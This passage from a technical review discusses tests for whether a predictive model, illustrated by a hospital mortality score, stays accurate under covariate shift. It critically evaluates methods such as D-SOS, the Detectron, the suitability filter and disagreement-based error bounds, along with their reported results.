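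They also predicted violent crime rates in American states from 42 demographic variables, using data from 1977 to 2014. When they split the records at random, so that there was no shift, all methods did about equally well. When they grouped similar states together and trained on one group, the mean squared difference between estimated and true error was 0.90 for cross-validation and between 0.56 and 0.71 for their method. Their method did better, but its estimates were still far off. They suggest that the relationship between demographics and crime may differ between states, which would violate the covariate shift assumption.

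### Testing a regression function over the target domain

Hou and Xia test something more specific than average loss. Let $f_*(x)$ be the true mean outcome for inputs $x$, and $f_0$ a candidate, such as a model's predicted length of stay. The null hypothesis is that they are equal throughout the target domain:

$$H_0: \mathbb{E}_T\big[(f_0(X) - f_*(X))^2\big] = 0.$$

This allows $f_0$ to be wrong for inputs that never occur in hospital B. The test uses kernel ridge regression, which fits a flexible curve and penalises it for being too wiggly. The steps are:

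1. Compute the truncated weights, $\min\{\rho(x), \tau\}$, for the labelled source cases.
2. Fit a weighted kernel ridge regression, $\hat f$, to the source outcomes.
3. Measure the root-mean-square distance between $\hat f$ and $f_0$ over the target inputs.
4. Multiply each residual of $\hat f$ by a random number from a normal distribution, after centring these numbers so that they sum to zero. Fit the same weighted regression to the products. The new curve is pure noise, so its root-mean-square height over the target inputs estimates how far $\hat f$ might be from $f_*$ by chance.
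5. Repeat step 4 many times and reject the null hypothesis if the distance in step 3 exceeds the 95th percentile of these heights.

This multiplier bootstrap is fast because the weights and inputs stay the same, so each repetition needs only a few matrix multiplications. It does not account for the bias from smoothing and truncation, so the analyst has to keep the penalty small enough for this bias to be negligible.

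Hou and Xia prove that the type I error approaches the chosen level in large samples. Their conditions include a known density ratio, bounded noise, a sufficiently smooth kernel, and limits on how often the ratio is very large. Power against any fixed departure approaches 1 if the estimation error and the critical value shrink to zero. But convergence may be slow. In one of the most favourable settings, with a bounded ratio, the bound on the error in the test's level shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/10}$. Halving this bound would take about 1,000 times as many observations, so simulations are a better guide to the test's behaviour at realistic sample sizes.

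In their simulation with 300 cases, the bootstrap's critical values were slightly too low, which would make the test reject slightly too often. The 90th percentile was 1.071 instead of the true 1.109 (3.4% too low), and the 95th was 1.162 instead of 1.222 (4.9% too low). But these bootstrap values came from a single representative data set. Across 1,000 data sets of the same size, tests at the 10% and 5% levels rejected a true null hypothesis 9.9% and 5.4% of the time. With 200 cases, the rates were 13.8% and 8.4%, so the test is unreliable in smaller samples even when the ratio is known.

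The shift in this simulation was also mild. The source inputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and the target inputs had a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The density ratio never exceeds 2.4, and after weighting, 300 cases have an effective sample size of about 172. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the test would perform between hospitals where a few patients receive most of the weight.

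Hou and Xia applied the test to 4,595 families in the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances. The survey is more likely to include some kinds of family than others, so each record has a weight for the number of American families it represents. Hou and Xia treated the unweighted records as the source domain and all American families as the target. They used the survey weights as the density ratio, so they did not have to estimate it from the inputs.

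They first tested four candidate predictions of transformed net worth from 33 inputs. Three were constants: zero, the unweighted mean and the weighted mean. The fourth was a kernel ridge regression trained on 1,400 unweighted records. The test rejected all four at the 10% level. The constants were unlikely to predict net worth well, so the rejection of the trained model is more interesting, but it doesn't show that the shift caused the error. Any model trained on 1,400 families will differ somewhat from the true function, so the null hypothesis would be false in the source domain too. The survey might also include wealthy families more often than others with the same recorded characteristics, in which case the difference between the domains would go beyond covariate shift.

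They also tested whether the probability of owning shares ever falls as usual income rises. The fitted curve was 0.0151 away from the nearest curve that never falls, below the critical value of 0.0252, so the test did not reject the hypothesis that the probability never falls. The 90% confidence interval for the true distance runs from 0 to 0.0403. The probability may fall at some incomes, but the data suggest that the true curve is within about 4 percentage points of one that never falls, in root-mean-square terms over American families. Hou and Xia construct the same kind of interval for a candidate prediction, so a hospital could compare the interval's upper end with the largest distance it would tolerate, instead of testing whether the model is exactly right.

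## Does a detected change in the inputs mean that the model will fail?

A hospital that has no outcomes yet can test whether its patients' inputs have the same distribution as the source data. This is simpler than reweighting. A rejection indicates that the distributions differ, but the model may still work just as well for the hospital's patients. The model may also work worse even when the test finds no difference.

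Let $r(x)$ be the model's expected loss for patients with inputs $x$. Under covariate shift, $r$ is the same in both domains, so the change in risk is

$$R_T(f) - R_S(f) = \int r(x)\,[p_T(x) - p_S(x)]\,dx = \text{Cov}_S\big(\rho(X), r(X)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the density ratio. (The covariance form requires overlap between the domains.) Risk rises if the kinds of patient that become more common are those for whom the model does badly. If the model does equally well for everyone, no change in the inputs can affect its risk. A test that only compares inputs uses $p_S$ and $p_T$ but has no information about $r$.

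### One test for each input

The KS test handles one number per patient, so analysts commonly run a separate test on each of the $K$ inputs. With 20 independent inputs and a cut-off of 0.05 for each, they would find at least one "change" 64% of the time between identical hospitals. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by rejecting only if the smallest p-value is below $\alpha/K$, here 0.0025. The chance of any false rejection is then at most 5%, however the inputs are related. (This covers one round of testing. A hospital that repeats the tests every week needs a further correction.)

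The correction makes each test less sensitive. With 500 patients per hospital, the critical KS distance rises from 0.086 for a single test to 0.116 for each of 20 tests. Testing each input separately also can't detect a change in how inputs are related, such as a stronger correlation between age and blood pressure, if the distribution of each input stays the same.

### A harmless change and a harmful one

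Suppose one of the 20 inputs is height, which the mortality score ignores and which is unrelated to the other inputs and to whether a patient dies. Hospital B's patients are on average one standard deviation taller than hospital A's, which gives a KS distance of 0.38 if heights are normally distributed. With 500 patients per hospital, the test is almost certain to reject, but the score's risk is the same in both hospitals.

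The change is harmless because height has nothing to do with the outcome. If tall patients died more often than others with the same readings, the score could do worse in hospital B because it ignores height.

Now suppose that 1% of hospital A's patients and 7% of hospital B's have severe kidney failure, and that these patients have higher creatinine levels than anyone else. In both hospitals, the score is wrong for 70% of these patients and 10% of the others. Its error rate rises from 10.6% in hospital A to 14.2% in hospital B, which exceeds the 3-point margin in the earlier examples. But the KS distance for creatinine is only 0.06, about half the critical value, so a test with 500 patients per hospital will nearly always miss the change. The critical value doesn't fall to 0.06 until there are about 1,860 patients per hospital.

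An analyst who knew that the score predicted poorly for patients with kidney failure could count those patients in each sample. If there were 5 in one sample and 35 in the other, the p-value would be about one in a million.

### What *Failing Loudly* found

The best-known comparison of tests for input shift is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They used two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), and altered the target images by, for example, adding noise, rotating images or removing some of the images in one class. The null hypothesis was that source and target images have the same distribution.

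An image has hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so they also tried reducing it to fewer numbers before testing. One method used the output probabilities of a classifier trained on the source domain, with one KS test per class. Another trained a domain classifier to tell source images from target ones and tested whether its accuracy on held-out images differed from 50%. The table shows how often some of the methods detected a shift at the 5% level, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

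| Method | 100 target images | 500 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's outputs | 47% | 65% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 47% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 53% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 42% | 67% |

KS tests on the classifier's outputs did best on average. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests of each number, with a Bonferroni correction, did about as well as MMD, which tests all the numbers jointly. Detection rates varied widely between shifts. With 10,000 images, the tests on outputs detected strong image distortions every time but slight noise only 10% of the time.

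A test on outputs would not detect the change in height, because the score's predictions don't depend on it. But a rejection doesn't show that the model is worse. If hospital B has older patients and the score correctly predicts more deaths, its outputs will have a different distribution.

*Failing Loudly* includes a real example of a harmless shift. COIL-100 is a set of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues used photographs from angles of 0° to 175° as the source and 180° to 355° as the target. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. They also found an apparently harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, far below the Bonferroni cut-off of about $6 \times 10^{-5}$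 for 784 pixels.

One proposed way to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones is to label the cases that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target domain, and check the model's accuracy on those. This reportedly requires labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. However, it measures accuracy on the most unusual cases, not the average over the domain. In the kidney example, most of the selected patients would have kidney failure. The score would be about 30% accurate for them, although it is 86% accurate in hospital B as a whole.

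### D-SOS

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) proposes D-SOS (dataset shift with outlier scores), a test that responds only to changes for the worse. Its null hypothesis is that the target sample is not substantively worse than the source sample, rather than that the two are equal. The analyst defines "worse" by choosing an outlier score, a number that is higher for more worrying cases. The score could measure how unusual a patient's inputs are or how uncertain the model's prediction is.

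For any threshold $s$, let $C_S(s)$ and $C_T(s)$ be the shares of source and target cases that score above it, and let $f_S$ be the density of the source scores. The test statistic is a weighted area under the ROC curve:

$$T = \int C_T(s)\,[1 - C_S(s)]^2\, f_S(s)\,ds.$$

The weight $[1 - C_S(s)]^2$ is close to 0 at low thresholds and close to 1 at high ones. Equivalently, $T$ is one third of the average of $V^3$ over the target cases, where $V$ is the proportion of source cases that score below a given target case. When both samples come from the same distribution, $V$ is uniform and $V^3$ averages 1/4, so $T$ is 1/12, or about 0.083. Because of the cube, moving a target case from the 90th percentile of the source scores to the top adds about 39 times as much to $T$ as moving one from the 10th percentile to the 20th.

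The test has four steps:

1. Choose a score for which higher values are worse.
2. Compute it for held-out source cases and for the target cases.
3. Compute $T$.
4. Shuffle the labels "source" and "target" among the scores many times and compute a one-sided permutation p-value for $T$.

The software's manual, Kamulete's *Dataset Shift with Outlier Scores*, gives the default as 2,000 shuffles. It warns that the test is invalid if the source scores come from the cases used to train the scoring model.

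Suppose the score in the kidney example ranks patients with kidney failure above everyone else. $T$ is then about 0.098 in hospital B, and with 500 patients per hospital the test would detect the change about 80% of the time, whereas the 20 KS tests would nearly always miss it. But this improvement depends on a score that ranks the right patients highest.

Kamulete compares D-SOS with non-inferiority tests, but a non-inferiority test requires evidence that any worsening is smaller than a chosen margin. The null hypothesis of D-SOS is that nothing is wrong, so a hospital with 20 patients will usually "pass". The permutation test also has no margin, so it can reject because of a negligible change. With about 110,000 cases per domain, it has 80% power to detect a rise in $T$ from 0.083 to 0.084. The software also offers a Bayesian version, which estimates the probability that $T$ exceeds a threshold.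 The default threshold is 1/12, and an analyst who sets it higher in advance is in effect choosing a margin.

A rejection by D-SOS is evidence that the target sample has more high-scoring cases than chance would explain. This suggests that the model will perform worse only to the extent that high scores are associated with high losses.

### When the most typical cases are the hardest

A tutorial for the software, Kamulete's *A 10-minute Crash Course*, shows how much the choice of score matters. It uses a classic dataset of 150 irises, with 50 flowers from each of three species and four measurements per flower. The task is to predict the species. Two thirds of the flowers form the training set and one third the test set, and the tutorial runs D-SOS with four scores:

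- the estimated probability that the flower belongs to the test set, as in a domain classifier;
- how isolated the flower's measurements are from those of other flowers;
- the error of a prediction for that flower by a model that was not trained on it;
- the standard error of the model's prediction.

Only the third score requires labels, and a hospital that had them could test the average loss directly.

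In one version, the test set contained the flowers with the most typical measurements, from the most densely populated regions of the data. As expected, the test based on isolation found nothing wrong, but the tests based on prediction error and standard error both gave evidence that the test set was worse. Two of the species, versicolor and virginica, overlap in a densely populated region, where the model cannot easily tell them apart. A hospital could have the same problem if its most common kind of patient was also the hardest to predict, and checking for unusual patients would not reveal it.

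In the other version, Kamulete split the flowers at random. The domain-classifier score gave a p-value of about 0.004, while the other three tests found little evidence of a problem. Both sets were random samples of the same flowers, so there was no shift to detect and the rejection was a type I error. The tutorial instead presents this result as an example of a harmless shift that a test of equal distributions would flag. COIL-100 is a better example of a real but harmless shift.

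### Detectron

Another approach is to ask whether the source data determine what the model should predict for the new cases. If two models fit the source data equally well but disagree about hospital B's patients, the source data give no reason to trust either of them there. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turn this idea into a test called the Detectron. For a classifier $f$ and $n$ unlabelled target cases, it works as follows:

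1. Train a new model $g$, starting from $f$, to predict the source labels correctly but to disagree with $f$ on the target cases. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means labelling each target case with the opposite of $f$'s prediction.
2. Give each target case a weight of $1/(n+1)$ in training. Disagreeing on all of them is then worth less than getting one more source case right.
3. Stop early if $g$'s accuracy on held-out source cases falls by more than 5%.
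4. Set aside the target cases on which $g$ disagrees with $f$, and train another model on the rest. Repeat this up to five models in all.
5. Record the disagreement rate, the share of target cases on which any of the new models disagreed with $f$.
6. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with $n$ held-out source cases in place of the target cases. Reject if the target disagreement rate exceeds the 95th percentile of these 100 rates.

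Step 6 is necessary because a flexible model can learn to disagree on almost any small set of cases by memorising them. Ginsberg and colleagues call this step a permutation test, although it draws new source samples instead of shuffling labels. With only 100 runs, the estimate of the 95th percentile is imprecise, so the true type I error rate could easily be 3% or 8%.

A second version uses the entropy of the models' averaged predictions, which is high when the models spread their probability evenly over the classes. It uses a KS test to compare the entropies of target and source cases, and calibrates the result in the same way.

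Ginsberg and colleagues tried both versions on three real shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected in much the same way as CIFAR-10, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on the newer set. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph node tissue, some with cancer. Accuracy fell from 93% at the three source hospitals to 81% at another hospital. For the UCI heart disease data, they trained a model based on decision trees on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested it on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in 100 random target samples. "Best other method" is the highest rate among seven alternatives, including the KS tests on outputs.

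| Data | Target cases | KS tests on outputs | Best other method | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| | 20 | 5% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| | 50 | 12% | 74% | 83% | 92% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 16% | 42% | 97% | 97% |
| | 20 | 38% | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| | 50 | 87% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 15% | 24% | 45% |
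| | 20 | 22% | 51% | 57% | 88% |
| | 50 | 46% | 98% | 82% | 100% |

The Detectron's advantage is clearest on the medical data with 10 or 20 cases. On CIFAR-10.1 with samples that small, the advantage could be due to chance, since each detection rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The disagreement version also did worse than a domain classifier on the heart disease data with 50 cases. The KS tests on outputs, the best method in *Failing Loudly*, rarely detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1, although the trained model made far more mistakes there.

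These experiments measure how well the methods detect shifts, but not whether they can distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. All three shifts reduced performance, so a method that rejected after every change in the inputs would have scored perfectly. With 50 labelled images from CIFAR-10.1, an exact test of whether accuracy had fallen below 87% would reject only about half the time. The entropy version rejects 92% of the time without labels because it detects that the images are different, which is easier than showing that the classifier is less accurate.

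Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if models that do well on the source data disagree more often on target cases. More disagreement does not always mean a higher loss, because when $g$ and $f$ disagree about whether a patient will die, $f$ may be the one that is right. The harmless change in height could also lead to a rejection if the training algorithm can use height. A new model could learn to predict the opposite of $f$ for very tall patients and lose little accuracy on the source data, because hospital A has few such patients.

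The opposite failure occurs when the models are too simple. In an example by Ginsberg and colleagues, a curve separates the two classes but the analyst uses only straight lines. Every line that fits the source data makes the same predictions for the target cases, so the test finds no disagreement even if those predictions are wrong. The Detectron also can't detect a change in the outcome given the inputs, because it never uses target outcomes.

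A rejection therefore justifies concluding that hospital B's patients differ from hospital A's in a way that this training algorithm can exploit. It is a good reason to collect outcomes, perhaps starting with the patients on whom the models disagree, since in the CIFAR experiments $f$ tended to be wrong on the cases where the first models disagreed. To draw any conclusion about the loss, the hospital needs those outcomes, or a method that makes further assumptions to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence.

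### More sensitive tests

In *MAGDiff*, Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) also tried to make the KS approach more sensitive, by using signals inside the neural network instead of its outputs. For each case, they record the signal passing through every connection in one layer and measure how far this pattern is from the average pattern for each class in the training data. They then run a KS test on the distances for each class, with a Bonferroni correction. They report that this detects covariate shift more often than KS tests on the outputs, often by a wide margin.

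The null hypothesis is still that the two distributions are equal, so a more sensitive test will also reject more often when a change is harmless. Arnal and colleagues argue that even shifts with little effect on accuracy can be important signs of wrong assumptions or changed conditions. For example, a slight change in creatinine readings might mean the hospital has replaced its laboratory equipment, which staff would want to know even if the score still worked.

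## Can a loss of accuracy be tested without labels from the target domain?

A hospital that has its patients' inputs but not their outcomes can test for a loss of accuracy only if it assumes something about those outcomes. Two versions of hospital B could have the same distribution of inputs but opposite outcomes for every patient, so that the mortality score is always right in one version and always wrong in the other. The analyst's data, which are hospital A's labelled patients and hospital B's inputs, would have the same distribution in both versions, so any test must reject with the same probability in both.

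This makes a non-inferiority test useless. A test that approves an always-wrong score at most 5% of the time also approves a perfect score at most 5% of the time, however many patients the hospital has. A test of equal risk is no more useful, because it rejects equally often whether the error rate has stayed the same or risen to 100%.

Assuming covariate shift solves the problem for patients like those in hospital A, because their outcomes there show what to expect in hospital B. It doesn't help with patients unlike any that hospital A has treated. Ben-David and colleagues proved formal limits of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). Pouget and colleagues cite that paper for the point that, without specific assumptions about how two domains differ, an analyst cannot ensure that estimated probabilities of a correct prediction match the true frequencies in the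 target domain. Every method in this section therefore adds an assumption, and its result is reliable only if that assumption holds.

### The suitability filter

Pouget and colleagues' suitability filter assumes that a classifier's outputs indicate how often it is right, and that they do so equally well in both domains. It works as follows:

1. Set aside two samples of labelled source cases that the classifier was not trained on.
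2. For every source and target case, compute 12 signals from the classifier's outputs. They include the highest class probability, how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and the gap between the two highest logits (the raw scores that the classifier converts into probabilities).
3. On one source sample, fit a logistic regression that uses the signals to estimate the probability that the classifier is right.
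4. Average these estimated probabilities over the other source sample and over the target cases. The two averages are the estimated accuracies.
5. Use a one-sided Welch's $t$-test of the null hypothesis that the estimated accuracy is lower in the target domain by more than a margin $m$. If the test rejects, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive".

There is no verdict of "unsuitable", so "inconclusive" can mean either that the classifier has failed or that the sample is too small.

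Suppose the estimated accuracy of the mortality score is 90% in hospital A and 88.5% in hospital B, with 1,000 patients from each and a margin of 3 points. If the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.12, the standard error of the difference is 0.54 points, the p-value is about 0.003, and the verdict is "suitable". Measuring the same two accuracies from real outcomes would give a standard error of 1.4 points and a p-value of 0.14.

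The filter seems to need fewer patients than a test with labels, but its standard error covers only the choice of patients, not errors in the estimated probabilities. If these probabilities are 4 points too high on average in hospital B, the true accuracy there is 84.5%. The score has then lost 5.5 points, and adding patients would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

The margin can be adjusted for such errors. Let $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ be the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy in the source and target domains. Pouget and colleagues prove that the rate of false approvals stays at or below the chosen level if the analyst replaces $m$ with

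$$m' = m + \delta_S - \delta_T.$$

(Their definition of the calibration error has the opposite sign, which would move the margin the wrong way.) Only the difference between the two hospitals' calibration errors matters, so the margin needs no adjustment if the estimates are equally optimistic. In the example, $m'$ is −1 point, so the test would have to show that hospital B's estimated accuracy is more than 1 point higher than hospital A's.

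But $\delta_T$ is unknown without target labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the model's owner periodically collect a small labelled sample from a potential user. With 100 labelled patients, the standard error of the estimated $\delta_T$ in the example would be about 3 points, as large as the original margin. The proof does not account for this error because it assumes the adjustment is known. Pouget and colleagues also note that no target labels are needed if the target domain consists of groups already present in the source. The analyst can then calibrate the estimates within each of many such groups, which is called multicalibration.

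### Results on satellite images

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three datasets from WILDS, a collection of data with naturally occurring shifts. The largest experiment, with nearly 29,000 runs, used FMoW, in which a classifier sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The target sets came from different years and regions. The margin was zero and the researchers did not adjust it, so the filter should have returned "suitable" only if accuracy was at least as high in the target set.

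The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 runs where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. Pouget and colleagues describe this as detecting such drops with 100% accuracy. A filter that always returned "inconclusive" would have achieved the same, so the result is informative only alongside how often the filter approved classifiers. It approved the classifier over 80% of the time when accuracy was more than 3 points higher in the target set, and every time when accuracy was more than 6 points higher. For gains of less than 3 points, it often returned "inconclusive".

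The runs provide less evidence than their number suggests. The researchers combined 46 target sets with 210 ways of choosing the source samples and three trained classifiers, for a total of 28,980 runs. Many of the target sets also overlap. For example, the set for 2016 includes the images from Europe in 2016.

In the FMoW runs where accuracy had fallen, the rate of false approvals was 2.7% for target sets from the same years as the training data and 1.8% for sets from later years. These averages include many large drops, which are easy to detect. A 5% guarantee also has to hold for a drop at the margin, where mistakes are most likely.

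A margin of zero also suits the filter. Its estimates of accuracy on the target sets were often too high, and the error grew as true accuracy fell, though by less than the fall in accuracy. If the estimates missed half of every drop, a loss of 5 points would look like 2.5, which would still count against a classifier with a margin of zero but would fall within a margin of 3. In a separate FMoW experiment with a margin of 5 points, Pouget and colleagues found that miscalibration raised the rate of false approvals.

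The choice of signals matters too. The highest logit alone did about as well as all 12 signals together, but the standard deviation of the logits alone gave false approvals 81% of the time on images from later years.

### How well do outputs predict accuracy elsewhere?

The filter belongs to a family of methods that estimate accuracy without labels. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is one of the simplest. If a classifier is 90% accurate in the source domain, the analyst finds the confidence level that 90% of source cases exceed. If only 85% of target cases exceed that level, the estimated target accuracy is 85%.

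*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 target datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies. A value of 1 means a method put the models in the right order, and a negative value means it tended to rank the worse models higher. The table shows three of the better methods. "Agreement" uses how often different models make the same prediction, and COTT compares the predicted labels in the target domain with the true labels in the source. The last column gives the number of methods, out of ten, with a correlation above 0.7.

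| Target data | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificially corrupted photographs) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 (lymph node tissue) | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had used most often, and much worse on many natural shifts. ATC had a correlation of at least 0.8 on all three datasets that Pouget and colleagues used to test the suitability filter, so confidence is informative on those datasets. Their results may not carry over to tissue images or chest X-rays.

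For CelebA and CheXpert, the target data were the group of cases on which models usually do worst. In CelebA, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, so classifiers learn to use sex as a shortcut and are confident that blond men are not blond. A risk score could fail in the same way if it learned from hospital A that patients who get a certain test usually survive, but hospital B gave that test to its sickest patients. The score would be confident about those patients but often wrong. To check whether narrow target groups were themselves the problem, Yu and colleagues tested five methods on one category of object at a time, without such a shortcut. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the shortcut is the more likely cause.

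A hospital with one score to assess needs more than a good rank correlation, because a method could rank 100 models perfectly and still overestimate the accuracy of each by 20 percentage points. A poor correlation is less worrying if all the models are about equally accurate, because small errors can then scramble the order.

### When several networks agree

Another approach looks at the predictions of several models instead of the confidence of one. Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin (2023), in *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics*, propose a test for a single input. The analyst trains several neural networks, each on a different bootstrap sample of the training data, and computes the variance $d(x)$ of their predictions $f_m(x)$ for the new input:

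$$d(x) = \operatorname{Var}_m\big(f_m(x)\big), \qquad p(x) = P\big(D \geq d(x)\big).$$

The null distribution of $D$ describes how much the networks disagree under the conditions they were trained for. A small p-value means that they disagree unusually strongly about this input, so the analyst should not rely on the prediction.

*Quantifying reliability and accuracy of machine learning models*, a short note on the method, gives an example. Ten networks learned the curve $\cos 2x$ from 50 points between −2 and 2. Their predictions overlapped inside that range and diverged outside it. At the 5% level, the test accepted almost every input inside the range and rejected every input outside it.

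The test assumes that networks disagree where they are wrong. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of the noise in the outcome, the variance between networks and the square of the bias, which is the error that the networks share on average. The test measures only the variance. If the analyst had fitted ten straight lines to the same data instead of ten flexible networks, every line would be nearly flat, at a height of about −0.19. At $x = 0$ the lines would differ by only about 0.1, so the test would accept the prediction, even though the true value there is 1 and every line would be wrong by about 1.2.

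Flexible networks avoid this mistake, but they still share their training data. If patients in hospital B are frailer than patients in hospital A with the same recorded values, every network trained in hospital A will make the same overly optimistic prediction. Agreement among the networks is therefore evidence that the training data determine the prediction, but not that the prediction is right.

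Each p-value also applies to a single input, not to the whole domain. Of 1,000 patients from an unchanged population, about 50 would have p-values below 0.05. A hospital could count such patients, and a count above about 61 would be significant at the one-sided 5% level if the patients were independent. But this would be another test for a change in the inputs, which need not affect accuracy.

### An upper limit from disagreement

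To detect a harmful shift, the Detectron trains models to disagree with the original one. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses a similar idea to put an upper limit on the error rate.

For two classifiers $f$ and $h$, let the disagreement discrepancy $\Delta(f, h)$ be the share of target cases on which they disagree minus the share of source cases on which they disagree. If $h$ always gave the true label, disagreeing with it would be the same as making an error, so

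$$R_T(f) = R_S(f) + \Delta(f, \text{truth}).$$

The true target labels are missing, so the analyst trains a critic $h$, another classifier that agrees with $f$ on source cases and disagrees with it on target cases as much as possible. The assumption is that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the truth. In other words, if the critic's labels were the real ones, $f$ would lose at least as much accuracy as it actually does. Rosenfeld and Garg then prove that, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$,

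$$R_T(f) \leq \hat R_S(f) + \hat\Delta(f, h) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\,\log(1/\alpha)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}},$$

where the hats mark values observed in held-out samples.

Suppose the score is wrong for 10% of hospital A's patients, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of patients in hospital A and 12% in hospital B. With 1,000 patients from each hospital and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit on hospital B's error rate is 10 + (12 − 2) + 8.7, or 28.7%. If hospital B could tolerate an error rate of 30%, it could reject the null hypothesis that its true error rate is at least 30%, and the test's type I error would be at most 5% if the assumption held. Most hospitals could not use a tight margin, because the last term alone exceeds 3 points unless each hospital supplies at least about 8,300 patients.

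If the critic could be any function, the assumption would be safe but the limit would be useless, since a sufficiently flexible critic can disagree with the classifier on every target case. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only linear critics, applied either to the features inside the neural network or to its logits. They argue that the worst case is unlikely, because nobody chose the target labels to make the classifier fail. This is plausible, but the example of the two hospitals shows that it cannot be proved.

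They compared their limit with four existing estimates on 11 image benchmarks. The table leaves out models trained with domain-adversarial methods. "Not too optimistic" means the true error rate was no higher than the estimate or limit.

| Method | Not too optimistic | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10% | 10.9 points |
| Difference of confidences | 17% | 10.6 points |
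| ATC | 29% | 6.7 points |
| Confidence optimal transport | 26% | 7.0 points |
| Disagreement limit, using logits | 99% | 14.9 points |
| Disagreement limit, using all features | 100% | 28.1 points |

An estimate that was equally likely to be too high or too low would score about 50% in the middle column. The existing methods overestimated accuracy for 71% to 90% of shifts, and by more when the true accuracy was lower. The disagreement limit almost never overestimated accuracy, but it was off by 15 points on average, so it can only reassure users who need much less accuracy than their model actually has.

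Domain-adversarial methods train a network so that its features look alike in both domains. A linear critic that agreed with $f$ in the source and disagreed in the target could tell the domains apart, so this training makes such critics hard to find even if the true labels have changed. As Rosenfeld and Garg expected, the limit based on logits was less reliable after this training, and it held for only 75% of shifts. With target labels, an analyst can also test the assumption behind the limit. For more than half of the datasets, Rosenfeld and Garg showed with high probability that the assumption had held.

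### Reproducing the change on labelled data

Inputs can change because the population has changed or because the data are faulty. Suppose hospital B's laboratory feed fails and its software fills in a normal creatinine value for every missing result. The records resemble those of healthier patients, but the patients are as ill as before. Importance weighting would give more weight to hospital A's healthy patients and estimate the wrong error rate.

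Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, tested importance weighting on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They measured the model's performance by its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who do leave with the share of leavers that the model finds. When users became less active, importance weighting estimated the new F1 score with an average error of 0.01. When a database fault instead recorded half the users as having no activity, the estimate's error was 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming that the score had not changed.

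Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on labelled source data:

1. Use the data system's records to identify faults, such as age missing for 60% of target cases.
2. Create the same fault in the source data by deleting ages at that rate and filling the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the source cases so that the inputs unaffected by the fault have the same distribution as in the target domain.
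4. Run the model on the altered cases and compute its weighted performance using the known labels.

The method assumes that the analyst has identified the faults correctly and that the source covers the target's values of the unaffected inputs. It also assumes that, among cases with the same unaffected inputs, the remaining inputs and the outcome have the same distribution in both domains. If age is the damaged input and hospital B's patients are older than source patients with the same other readings, the weights will not correct for the difference.

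Leest and colleagues simulated six kinds of fault, such as missing values, outdated records and changed units. They used the 12 datasets of TableShift, a benchmark of tabular data with different populations, and three others on subscribers, trip durations and loans. The table shows the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when values were missing.

| Estimate | TableShift | Subscribers | Loan defaults |
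|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Importance weighting on all recorded inputs | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproduce both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes usually gave the smallest error, but assuming no change did slightly better for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data. The faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the researchers gave the method an exact description of them. When they introduced four faults at once and described only some of them, the errors grew with the number left out.

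The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help by comparing performance with and without one fault. In a simulated 12-week subscriber example, a database fault in week 6 affected a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have improved performance only slightly. The largest gain that week came from correcting how the system recorded payment methods. A monitoring system that measured only the size of each change could have led engineers to choose the wrong repair.

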